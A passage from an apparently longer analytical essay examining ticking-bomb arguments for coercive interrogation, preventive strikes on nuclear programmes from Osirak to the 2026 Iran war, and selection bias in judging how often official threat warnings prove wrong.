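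CIA lawyers had raised the idea in a November 2001 draft, calling it a "novel application" of the defence. The Senate committee that later investigated concluded that they were preparing a legal excuse. The CIA replied that its lawyers had meant "novel" as a warning, because no American court had ever accepted such an argument. That may be true of the draft, but the Justice Department still adopted the argument.

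### Frankfurt, 2002

The closest known match to the ticking bomb story is a kidnapping in September 2002. Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, abducted Jakob von Metzler, the eleven-year-old son of a Frankfurt banker, and demanded a million euros. The police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him, but he would not say where the boy was. The next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief, feared that Jakob was dying and told an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. Gäfgen gave the location within about ten minutes, but he had killed Jakob on the day of the kidnapping.

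The police had the right man, and he quickly told the truth when threatened, but the child was already dead. Daschner could not have known that, so his fear was reasonable although it proved wrong. But the court that tried him found that the police had not yet tried every milder option, and some of his own staff had opposed the threat.

Daschner had recorded his order in the police file, which made it possible to judge him. In 2004 a Frankfurt court rejected his plea of necessity because the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable. It convicted him and the officer, but took their motives into account and imposed only suspended fines. The judges at Gäfgen's trial excluded his earlier confessions, but he confessed again in court and received a life sentence for murder. In 2010 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment, though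 not severe enough to count as torture, and that the fines were too light to deter anyone. It found Gäfgen's trial fair because his conviction rested on the new confession.

The German courts thus kept the ban absolute but showed mercy in sentencing. Someone who believes a bomb is ticking can still break the law under this arrangement, but has to be sure enough to risk a conviction. The European judges' objection is serious, however, because officials may be willing to break the ban if the penalty is nearly nothing.

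### The CIA programme

In her foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence study, committee chair Dianne Feinstein asks readers to remember the fear of late 2001. Someone had begun mailing anthrax to newsrooms and senators a week after the September 11 attacks, and officials expected further attacks. But the CIA, drawing on its own experience, had told Congress in 1989 that inhumane methods "will probably result in false answers".

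The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) drew on more than six million pages of agency documents. Its findings are relevant to each of the six conditions.

| Condition | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| The bomb exists | Intelligence and police officials judged that some of the plots the CIA said it had stopped were infeasible or had never got beyond ideas |
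| The captive knows | At least 26 of the 119 prisoners did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention; 7 of the 39 whom it coerced produced no intelligence |
| Time is short | Interrogators left Abu Zubaydah for 47 days without asking him anything |
| Force gets the truth | Several prisoners invented information, some of it about the threats that worried the CIA most |
| Nothing else would work | Other prisoners gave important, accurate information before any coercion, or without it |
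| The practice stays confined | CIA officers coerced at least 17 prisoners without approval from headquarters, and the agency went on using coercion until November 2007 |

Pakistani and American agents captured Abu Zubaydah in March 2002. FBI agents questioned him first, and he gave them information that the CIA itself later described as vital. The CIA then isolated him for 47 days while officials prepared a harsher plan to get at his "most important secret", the next attack on the United States. That delay is hard to reconcile with a ticking bomb. He never revealed such an attack, but the interrogation team counted the coercion as a success because it made them more confident that he had not been holding anything back, reasoning under which no result could have counted as a failure.

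Mistakes about one prisoner also led the CIA to detain others. It detained two people solely because of claims that another prisoner had made up under coercion, and it held a man with an intellectual disability to put pressure on a relative. After one wrongful detention, the CIA told Congress that its director believed the scale "tips decisively" towards accepting false connections over missed ones. That policy is defensible for deciding whom to watch, but the CIA was using it to decide whom to imprison in secret.

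The main dispute is over 20 counterterrorism successes that the CIA credited to the programme, some of which it had used to persuade the Justice Department that coercion was lawful. The committee found that in some cases nothing prisoners said during or after coercion was connected to the success. In the others, it found that the CIA already had the information from elsewhere or that the prisoner had given it before the coercion started.

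The CIA answered in June 2013. It agreed that it had been unprepared, had detained some people on a faulty legal basis and had never properly tested whether its methods worked. It also admitted a conflict of interest, since the contractors who devised the methods helped to evaluate them. But it maintained that the programme had produced unique intelligence and saved lives. By its own count, it had always described 11 of the 20 successes accurately, had been imprecise about eight, mostly in minor ways, and had seriously misdescribed one, a plot in Karachi. The CIA's *Note to Readers* (2014) corrected several errors in this reply. For example, the CIA had said that some information about a second would-be shoe bomber was unavailable to it, but that information had appeared in a CIA briefing in January 2002.

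Both sides had weaknesses. The committee interviewed no CIA officials because a criminal investigation was under way, but it used interviews recorded by the agency's inspector general. Republican critics quoted in MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) called the committee's report politically motivated and cited John Brennan, later the CIA's director, who had described it as a "prosecutor's brief". The agency's reviewers were judging their own employer and had studied only part of the report, which was almost 6,000 pages long.

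The two accounts are sometimes close, as in the search for Osama bin Laden. The committee found that the CIA had much of the critical information about bin Laden's courier from other sources, and that Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda prisoner, had told interrogators a good deal about the courier before they coerced him. The CIA replied that it could not tell the courier apart from bin Laden's many other associates until prisoners put the earlier reports in context. Both claims could be true, but neither shows that coercion was necessary.

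The agency took no position on whether coercion was necessary. It wrote that whether it could have got the same intelligence by other means "is and will forever remain unknowable". That is fair as history, but it is a damaging admission because the CIA had told the Justice Department that the information was "otherwise unavailable". If this is unknowable, the CIA did not know it when it made that claim. The burden of proof lay with the people who wanted to break the rule, and the agency could not meet it because it had never compared coercion with ordinary questioning.

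### Lasting costs

The programme cost well over $300 million, not counting staff, and strained relations with some allies, though the CIA thinks the committee exaggerated the diplomatic damage. One prisoner, Gul Rahman, died in November 2002 at a site where the agency had put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge. The CIA later conceded that it should have held someone formally accountable.

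Coercive interrogation is still hampering the prosecution of the men accused of the September 11 attacks. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the alleged planner, has been in American custody since 2003 and at Guantánamo Bay since 2006. According to ABC News' *Trial remains elusive for purported mastermind accused of plotting 9/11 attacks* (2026), a military judge ruled in August 2026 that prosecutors could not use a confession that Mohammed allegedly made to the FBI in 2007, because the CIA's earlier treatment of him had tainted it. The government chose not to appeal, partly to avoid more delay. The judge has set the trial of Mohammed and three others for 5 June 2028, almost 27 years after the attacks, and some lawyers doubt that it will ever take place.

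Military prosecutors had tried to end the case in 2024 with a plea deal in which the defendants would admit guilt in return for life sentences, as PBS's *Appeals court throws out plea deal for alleged mastermind behind 9/11 attacks* explains. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cancelled the deal within days, and in July 2025 an appeals court upheld the cancellation. ABC News' *Supreme Court rejects effort to revive Khalid Sheikh Mohammed plea deal* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused to revive the deal in October 2026. Families of the victims disagree about what should happen now. Terry Strada, whose husband died at the World Trade Center, wants a trial with the death penalty available and would rather see Mohammed stay at Guantánamo indefinitely than give that up.

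Politics, including the opposition that stopped a civilian trial in New York in 2009, caused part of the delay. But the ruling on the confession resulted directly from the decision to use coercion. Nobody in 2002 seems to have given much weight to whether coercion would make the prisoners harder to convict.

### The same pattern elsewhere

One sign of such claims is that officials present a choice between the drastic measure and catastrophe, and leave out the options in between. In 1942 those options included surveillance, individual arrests and guards at aircraft factories. It helps to ask for a written list of the alternatives, with the reason for rejecting each and the name of someone who argued for it. The CIA chose its methods without consulting the government's experienced interrogators.

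Another sign is a claim that time is running out. The useful questions are what sets the deadline and whether the people announcing it act as if they believe it. The Army took nearly four months after Pearl Harbor to issue its first exclusion order, then told the courts there had been no time for hearings. In Iraq, the deadline came mainly from American military and political plans.

The hardest sign to notice is an imagined case used in place of a real one, because the imagined case is vivid and nobody can check it. Opinio Juris' *Dershowitz and the "Ticking Time-Bomb" Fantasy* (2008) recounts a story that a speaker named Ben Ami told Harvard law students. A suspect asked to sleep before he talked, his questioners agreed, and the next day a bomb destroyed an embassy. The story was untrue, and Ben Ami recalled phoning Dershowitz to correct it and being told that it was a good story and he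 should leave it.

In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, said of Iraq that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". The image made waiting for proof sound suicidal, but it contained no information about Iraq. Sometimes there is only one option and very little time, as there may be for a pilot with a failing engine. The person asking for the drastic measure should then be able to identify the specific threat.

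## Does striking first work? Attacks on feared weapons programmes

People who claim that only an attack will stop another country's weapons programme usually argue that time is short. They say the enemy will soon have a terrible weapon, or will soon move its programme out of reach, and that a strike now will end the danger. International law has rules about how imminent a threat must be to justify an attack. There is little evidence about whether strikes end the danger, because governments have bombed nuclear plants in only a few countries.

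### When a threat counts as imminent

In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into American territory and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The raid killed an American, and Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard but said the raid had met it. Lawyers still use this *Caroline* test, which requires that the feared attack is imminent and that nothing milder would stop it.

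The UN Charter of 1945 bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which, read literally, means a country must wait until it is attacked. The United States and some other governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, so on their reading a pre-emptive attack can be lawful but a preventive war cannot. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the burden of justifying force falls on the state that uses it.

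The Bush administration tried to widen the imminence test in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that terrorists and hostile states would not mass troops at a border before using weapons of mass destruction, so the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". A missile or a hidden bomb gives less warning than an army, but without a time and place the test requires only that an enemy is hostile and could do great harm, which is true of several countries in any year. The administration did not use the doctrine as its legal case for invading Iraq. It claimed that Iraq had broken the terms of a ceasefire, according to *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), an article on the security law website Just Security.

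Some lawyers also argue that a danger can be imminent because the defender is about to lose its last good chance to act, even if the enemy's attack is years away. This makes some sense when a plant is about to move deep underground, but it means the defender's own military planning can create the emergency.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and that bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive material. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The United States voted to condemn it because it saw no evidence that Iraq had planned an attack and did not accept that the capacity to destroy another state justified striking first.

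Opinion later shifted in Israel's favour. Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and many officials partly credited the raid. But *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, found, using Iraqi sources, that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards a bomb without an organised programme to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been there to notice any attempt. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors failed to detect. The political scientist Dan Reiter cited estimates that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000. American analysts were shocked to learn after the Gulf War how far it had progressed.

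The raid still has a reasonable defence. Saddam was interested in nuclear weapons before 1981, and Iraq spent the next ten years on a slower route to a bomb without finishing one. Some of the Iraqi scientists also had a reason to describe their early work as harmless.

The two sides disagree mostly about how determined Iraq already was. A country's chance of getting a bomb is the chance that its leaders try to build one, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. Suppose, for illustration, that before a raid the leaders are 30% likely to try and 60% likely to succeed if they do, which gives an 18% chance of a bomb. If the raid halves the chance of success but makes the leaders 90% likely to try, the chance of a bomb rises to 27%. If they were 90% likely to try with or without the raid, it cuts the chance from 54% to 27%. The case for a strike therefore depends on the leaders'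 resolve, which satellites can't measure, as well as on the reactor, which they can photograph.

### Syria, 2007, and China, 1964

Israel's second raid on a reactor had a better result. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American officials, who had photographs from inside the building, later identified it as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. President Bush had declined to order an American strike because his agencies had high confidence that the site was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to deny everything and not retaliate.

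Nobody has shown that Syria tried to build another reactor. Islamic State later captured the area, so the raid may have prevented something worse than Israel had feared. But conditions were unusually favourable, because Syria had a single, above-ground reactor, could not easily replace it without foreign help, and wanted to pretend it had never existed.

The United States considered a similar attack on China. John F. Kennedy's officials feared that a Chinese bomb would make Mao Zedong more aggressive, and they studied air strikes and sabotage. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow asked Khrushchev about joint action, without success. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that China would probably stay cautious because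 American forces were so much stronger, and that bombing would only delay its weapons programme. George Rathjens, at the government's arms control agency, thought that Johnson had underestimated the danger and that a strike might discourage other countries from building bombs.

In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed it was uranium, so an attack based on their estimates might have concentrated on the wrong plant.

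China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a fairly small arsenal. It fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, but neither side used nuclear weapons. But China's bomb helped push India towards building its own, and China later helped Pakistan's programme. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads by 2025. The officials of 1964 were probably right not to attack, because an attack would certainly have been an act of war and the worst they feared has not happened, though luck may be part of the reason there has been no nuclear war in the 60 years since.

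### What comparisons can show

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have looked beyond single cases. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) examined which programmes governments attacked or seriously considered attacking between 1941 and 2000. Governments were more likely to do so if they had recently fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had sharply different foreign policies. *Attacking the Atom* (2011) found that some attacks had delayed the target's programme, mainly by destroying plants that were hard to replace, but that their overall success was modest.

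Most of these attacks took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in Norway and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Israel's two raids are the main peacetime examples before 2025. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and their results differed.

The first study also shows why a simple comparison would mislead. Governments attack the programmes of countries they already consider dangerous, so programmes that nobody bombed differ from the bombed ones in other ways. South Africa, Libya, Taiwan and Sweden all gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes without being bombed, but their leaders may have been easier to persuade. North Korea is the awkward case for advocates of restraint. The Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994 but instead negotiated a freeze on plutonium production that lasted about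 eight years. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A strike might have prevented that, or it might have started a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people in and around Seoul.

### Iran, June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had a far larger nuclear programme than Iraq had in 1981. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, although US intelligence agencies judged that it was not building a bomb. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel started bombing that day, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts, and the inspectors have still not seen the plant.

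The United States joined on 22 June with Operation Midnight Hammer, and a ceasefire ended the campaign after 12 days. President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, but the Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated that they had set the programme back by months, not years. The agency's director later lost his job, apparently for contradicting the president, according to *Missing Intelligence* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute. The early estimate was made with low confidence and may have understated the damage to the plants, since all three known to be operating were destroyed or badly damaged.

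Before the attack, inspectors knew how much declared highly enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. They no longer know either, because Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to the uranium or let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The attack damaged the programme, but it also disrupted inspections, which were the best way to measure it.

### "Within two weeks"

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In his address that day, which CTV News published, Trump said the aim was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime". On 4 March he told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks.

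Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote in testimony for a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 18 March that the June strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme. She added that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild it, according to *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026). She left that passage out when she spoke, and told senators that time had been running long. She said instead that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but they would give a listener quite different impressions. Zeale reported that, under questioning, she confirmed the written passage was the agencies' assessment.

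| Trump's public claim | What the agencies or inspectors reported |
|---|---|
| Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks | Iran had made no effort to rebuild enrichment; the IAEA's director had "no evidence" of it building a bomb |
| Iran planned missiles that could reach the United States | Iran had technology it could use to begin developing a long-range missile before 2035, if it chose to |
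| The war had "obliterated" the regime (16 March) | The regime was "intact but largely degraded" |

Joe Kent, who directed the National Counterterrorism Center, had resigned the day before the hearing. He wrote in a letter that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation" and that Trump had started the war under pressure from Israel and its American lobby. Axios' *No imminent threat* (2026) printed the letter in full and noted that Democrats had opposed Kent's appointment because of his ties to far-right figures and his embrace of conspiracy theories. The letter is weaker evidence than Gabbard's testimony, since Kent was giving his own opinion and nuclear programmes were not his centre's main subject. Asked whether the intelligence supported Kent's view, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, answered that it "reflects the contrary" (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard won't say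 whether she warned Trump*).

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. She replied that only the president could determine what was imminent, and that this was not the agencies' responsibility. Jacobson (2026), in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats*, asked specialists about her answer, and they mostly disagreed with it. Stephen Marrin, who teaches intelligence analysis, said that judging how imminent a threat is was "absolutely" the agencies' job.

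Her answer confused a decision with a question of fact. The president decides whether a danger justifies using force, and can overrule the agencies. How soon Iran could build a bomb is a question of fact, and the agencies routinely answer such questions. In 2002, for example, they told Congress when Iraq might have a bomb. If imminence is whatever the president determines, it no longer limits the president.

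The agencies themselves got the Iraq estimate wrong, and officials then repeated it with the doubts removed. In 2026 the public claim went beyond anything the agencies are known to have assessed. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) argues that this was not an intelligence failure, because the agencies had warned of the risks and the president preferred advisers who made war sound manageable. Ratcliffe had reportedly called an Israeli plan to topple the regime "farcical". The article relies partly on press accounts of closed meetings, and some evidence may still be secret. Karoline Leavitt, Trump's press secretary, said the president had strong evidence that Iran was going to attack first, but gave no details.

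Better sources and franker footnotes might have improved the Iraq estimate, but they would do little about a president who claims more than a sound estimate supports. In that case, a legislator asked to support an attack can at least demand the agencies' written judgement on timing, including any dissents, and compare it with the president's speech.

### The case for the war

The State Department's Legal Adviser published the fullest official defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), on 21 April. That was almost two months after the war began, as Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) pointed out. Oddly, given the president's address, the adviser wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that Iran had attacked American forces for years through its own military and allied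 militias, and had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. In his view, the war therefore continued an existing conflict, and nobody had to show afresh that an attack was near.

Supporters had already made a similar argument. JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close military ties with Israel, and a post on a Duke University site, *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), both quoted Brian Egan, a legal adviser under President Obama. Egan said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before each new strike until hostilities end. The State Department extended that rule from armed groups to states.

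Whether the new attack was lawful depends largely on whether the fighting of June 2025 had ended. The adviser argued that it had only paused, because all sides went on planning for more. A critic of the American letter to the Security Council, writing in Just Security, replied that the Defense Secretary had himself announced "the end of the 12-day war", and that an old conflict does not make a new attack lawful. The critics have the stronger argument. If planning for war were enough to keep a conflict going through eight months of ceasefire, hostile neighbours could lawfully attack each other at almost any time.

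The practical case is stronger than the legal one. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and a country as small as Israel might not survive even a few nuclear explosions. Iran had also shut inspectors out and would not account for its uranium. The State Department argued that the last effective chance to protect civilians would come before Iran had a weapon, because self-defence would be futile once a warhead was on a launcher. That is hard to dispute as a general point, but it doesn't show that the last chance fell in February 2026, when by the agencies' own account Iran was not rebuilding its enrichment plants.

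Diplomacy had not clearly run out either. On 26 February Iran had offered to pause enrichment for several years and then run a limited programme under broad IAEA oversight, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. The association, which opposed the war, had heard the offer described but had not seen it, and thought the plan for later enrichment rested on an overambitious reactor programme. Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. The CIA had just located Khamenei, which RUSI's commentators describe as decisive in the choice to strike at once. If so, the deadline came from the chance to kill him rather than from Iran's progress towards a bomb.

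### Iran in December 2026

By mid-March, Gabbard testified, the war had largely destroyed Iran's ability to project conventional power. But Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, and attacked neighbouring states. Crude oil, which had cost about $67 a barrel before the war, rose above $100 several times in the first weeks. An American missile hit an Iranian school and killed about 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association put the war's total death toll in the thousands by June.

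The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June they signed a memorandum in which Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, which would at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end sanctions. The memorandum left enrichment to a later deal, although before the war Iran had reportedly offered to pause it for a long time. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes how the ceasefire broke down two weeks after the memorandum was announced. The 60 days set aside for negotiations ran out in August.

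The two sides still exchange strikes, though the fighting is less intense than in the spring, and talks had stalled by late November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). American forces are blockading Iran's ports. On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* quoted Trump as saying it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it has a new government. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argues in *The Iran War* (2026) that the United States is losing the war despite winning nearly every engagement.

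Iran's nuclear programme is harder to assess than it was before the first strike. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the last quarter. The IAEA told its members in November that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has also threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges it to accept inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* (2026), the attacks set back Iran's nuclear capabilities but may have ruined the chances of an effective deal for years.

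If Iran's leaders still have no plan to build a bomb, the strikes have gained time but done great harm. If the attacks persuaded them that they need one, as the Osirak raid seems to have persuaded Saddam, they may still have the uranium, and nobody outside Iran can check whether they do. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency's inspectors had been ready to return "for a long time now".

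## How often are such warnings wrong? Missed threats and selection bias

Japanese American internment, the missile gap and the invasion of Iraq show a good deal about how official warnings of catastrophe fail, but not how often they do. These cases are famous because the warnings were wrong, so concluding from them that such warnings are nearly always wrong would be selection bias. Estimating the error rate also requires counting the warnings that came true and the many that have been forgotten.

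### A hundred warnings

Suppose a government receives 100 warnings of serious threats over several decades, and 20 of the threats are real. It acts drastically on 30 of the warnings and sets the other 70 aside.

| | Threat was real | Threat was not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acted | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Government did not act | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A historian of overreaction would write about the 18 times the government acted against a threat that did not exist, and readers might decide that drastic measures are always mistaken, although 12 of the 30 measures (40%) met a real danger. A historian of surprise attacks would write about the eight real threats the government ignored. Those readers might decide that the government should act on every warning, which would have meant 80 drastic measures against threats that did not exist.

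The book on overreaction would still have 18 chapters, one for each mistake, if the government had acted correctly 162 times instead of 12, but the mistakes would then be 10% of its drastic measures instead of 60%. Such a book can explain how mistakes happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen, just as crash reports can't be used to estimate how safe flying is. *Assessing estimative accuracy*, an article on intelligence estimates, likewise objects to judging the agencies by inquiries into their conspicuous failures.

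Some people list missed threats instead. An article from the Jewish Policy Center, an American group that favours a strong defence, claims that US intelligence has "not once" accurately predicted when a hostile state would get nuclear weapons. This is not quite true, because Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced in late September 1964 that China might soon test a bomb, and China did so within weeks. The list also omits the programmes that the agencies overestimated.

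### Threats that governments missed

On 27 November 1941 Washington sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning". The officials who wrote it expected Japan to attack South-East Asia or the Philippines. In Hawaii, General Short worried more about sabotage by local Japanese, so he had the Army's aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard. No sabotage came, but the precaution made the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December worse, because the aircraft were easy targets. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans.

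The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American intelligence agencies, scientists and military leaders had mostly agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date (Houghton, *The Principal Uncertainty*, 2013). *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) reports that General Groves expected it to take 20 years and that President Truman said "never". In 1944 Groves's intelligence staff had correctly concluded that Germany was far behind, but the United States broke up much of that organisation after the war and was slow to rebuild it. Analysts then had hardly any information from the Soviet Union, so they based many of their estimates of its progress on how long the work had taken Americans and Germans.

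Israel's military intelligence had more evidence in 1973. It could see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing, but it believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the weapons to hold off Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack alone. The agency's chief, Eli Zeira, therefore judged war unlikely until almost the last moment. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed.

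George Tenet's warnings before 11 September 2001 lacked a time and place, but the government held some of the missing details. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix had suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The CIA knew by March 2000 that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001.

The World Health Organization declared its highest level of international alarm over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but most Western governments waited until March to take strong measures. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza.

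Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and the Soviet missiles in Cuba were also missed threats. In September 1962, Sherman Kent's board, which had overestimated the Soviet missile force two years earlier, judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the missiles were already on their way. Kent later defended the estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*.

Missed threats and false alarms have much the same causes. Israeli analysts in 1973 and American analysts of Iraq in 2002 fitted new facts to old theories. Guesses about the first Soviet bomb, like later ones about Soviet missiles, were based on little direct evidence. A government can't fix these problems by becoming generally bolder or more sceptical.

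### How one error breeds the other

US intelligence agencies failed to detect large parts of Iraq's early nuclear programme, and that surprise pushed analysts towards alarm in 2002. It had already been used to question a different estimate. In 1995 the agencies judged that over the next 15 years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the American mainland. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* argued against trusting this estimate, partly because of the Iraq failure. The failure was a fair reason to examine the estimate closely, but it was not evidence about missiles, and the estimate held up. North Korea was the first such country to test an ICBM, in 2017.

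A false alarm can also make people slower to act on the next warning. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised its army against an attack that Zeira had said was unlikely. No attack came, so Zeira looked right, and a second expensive mobilisation was harder to justify in October.

When people react to a scandal by changing how readily they act, they usually reduce either missed threats or false alarms and increase the other. Suppose the government in the table responds to its eight missed threats by acting on 55 warnings instead of 30. It might catch 17 of the 20 real threats instead of 12, but it would also act on 38 false alarms instead of 18. After enough false alarms, a new inquiry will tell it to act less readily. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, call this "accountability ping-pong", a phrase they take from earlier research. The only way to reduce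 both errors is to get better at telling real threats from false ones.

American estimators in the Cold War often deliberately hedged towards the most plausible worst case, according to a chapter in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. They thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would lead only to unnecessary insurance. The chapter objects that they treated Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans were partly a reaction to what the United States did. An overestimate could therefore help create the threat it described.

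### Disasters that did not happen

When a drastic measure prevents a disaster, the warning can look false. Suppose a government takes 30 drastic measures, 12 of them against real threats, and in nine of those 12 cases it prevents the harm so completely that no proof of the danger remains. An observer would count 27 false alarms, or 90%, when the true figure is 18, or 60%.

The year-2000 computer problem is the best-known dispute of this kind. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate or stop. By common estimates, governments and companies spent at least $300 billion on repairs. 1 January 2000 passed with only scattered faults. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the Pentagon could not process data normally from some spy satellites for several days.

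Sceptics pointed out that Italy, South Korea and Russia had done much less to fix the Y2K bug and had hardly any more trouble. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares people who took the precaution with people who did not. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries depended less on computers, often used foreign software that its makers had already corrected, and could fix faults as they appeared. Both sides are probably partly right. Programmers found real errors in important systems and could prove it by setting a test machine's clock forward. But the countries that did little would have suffered far more if every part of the worldwide effort had been necessary.

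So we can sometimes establish that a measure averted a disaster. This is easier when someone can test the mechanism without letting the disaster happen, or when a comparable group went without the measure. Few people call the ozone warnings of the 1980s a false alarm, even though the 1987 treaty prevented most of the damage, because scientists measured the ozone hole and the chemicals that caused it. A claim of prevention backed by neither a test nor a comparison deserves little weight, and most of the CIA's claims for coercive interrogation had neither.

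### Counting every forecast

A better way to find how often warnings are wrong is to collect all of a source's forecasts, including the dull ones, and check what happened. Researchers have done this for nuclear weapons, and their results seem to contradict each other.

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates with the actual progress of 16 of the roughly 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. An early version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly because policy distorted the analysis. Koch's University of Chicago magazine article, *Weapons grade*, reports that Montgomery put the number of overestimates at nine out of 16 in 2010.

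All 16 of those countries had caused concern about a weapons programme, so the figure leaves out every country that the agencies correctly dismissed. It measures exaggeration of suspected programmes, not alarm over nothing. Verdicts on warnings can also change. Montgomery cited as dubious the American claim that North Korea had a uranium enrichment programme, but in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges. That did not prove that the original claims had been right in detail.

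Alex Bollfrass, then at Harvard, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from British, American and German archives. He wrote on the political science site Good Authority that American and British estimates had been correct well over 90% of the time during the Cold War, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The results probably differ partly because Bollfrass calculated a share of estimates and Montgomery a share of countries. A few prominent mistakes affect a share of 16 countries much more than a share of many routine estimates.

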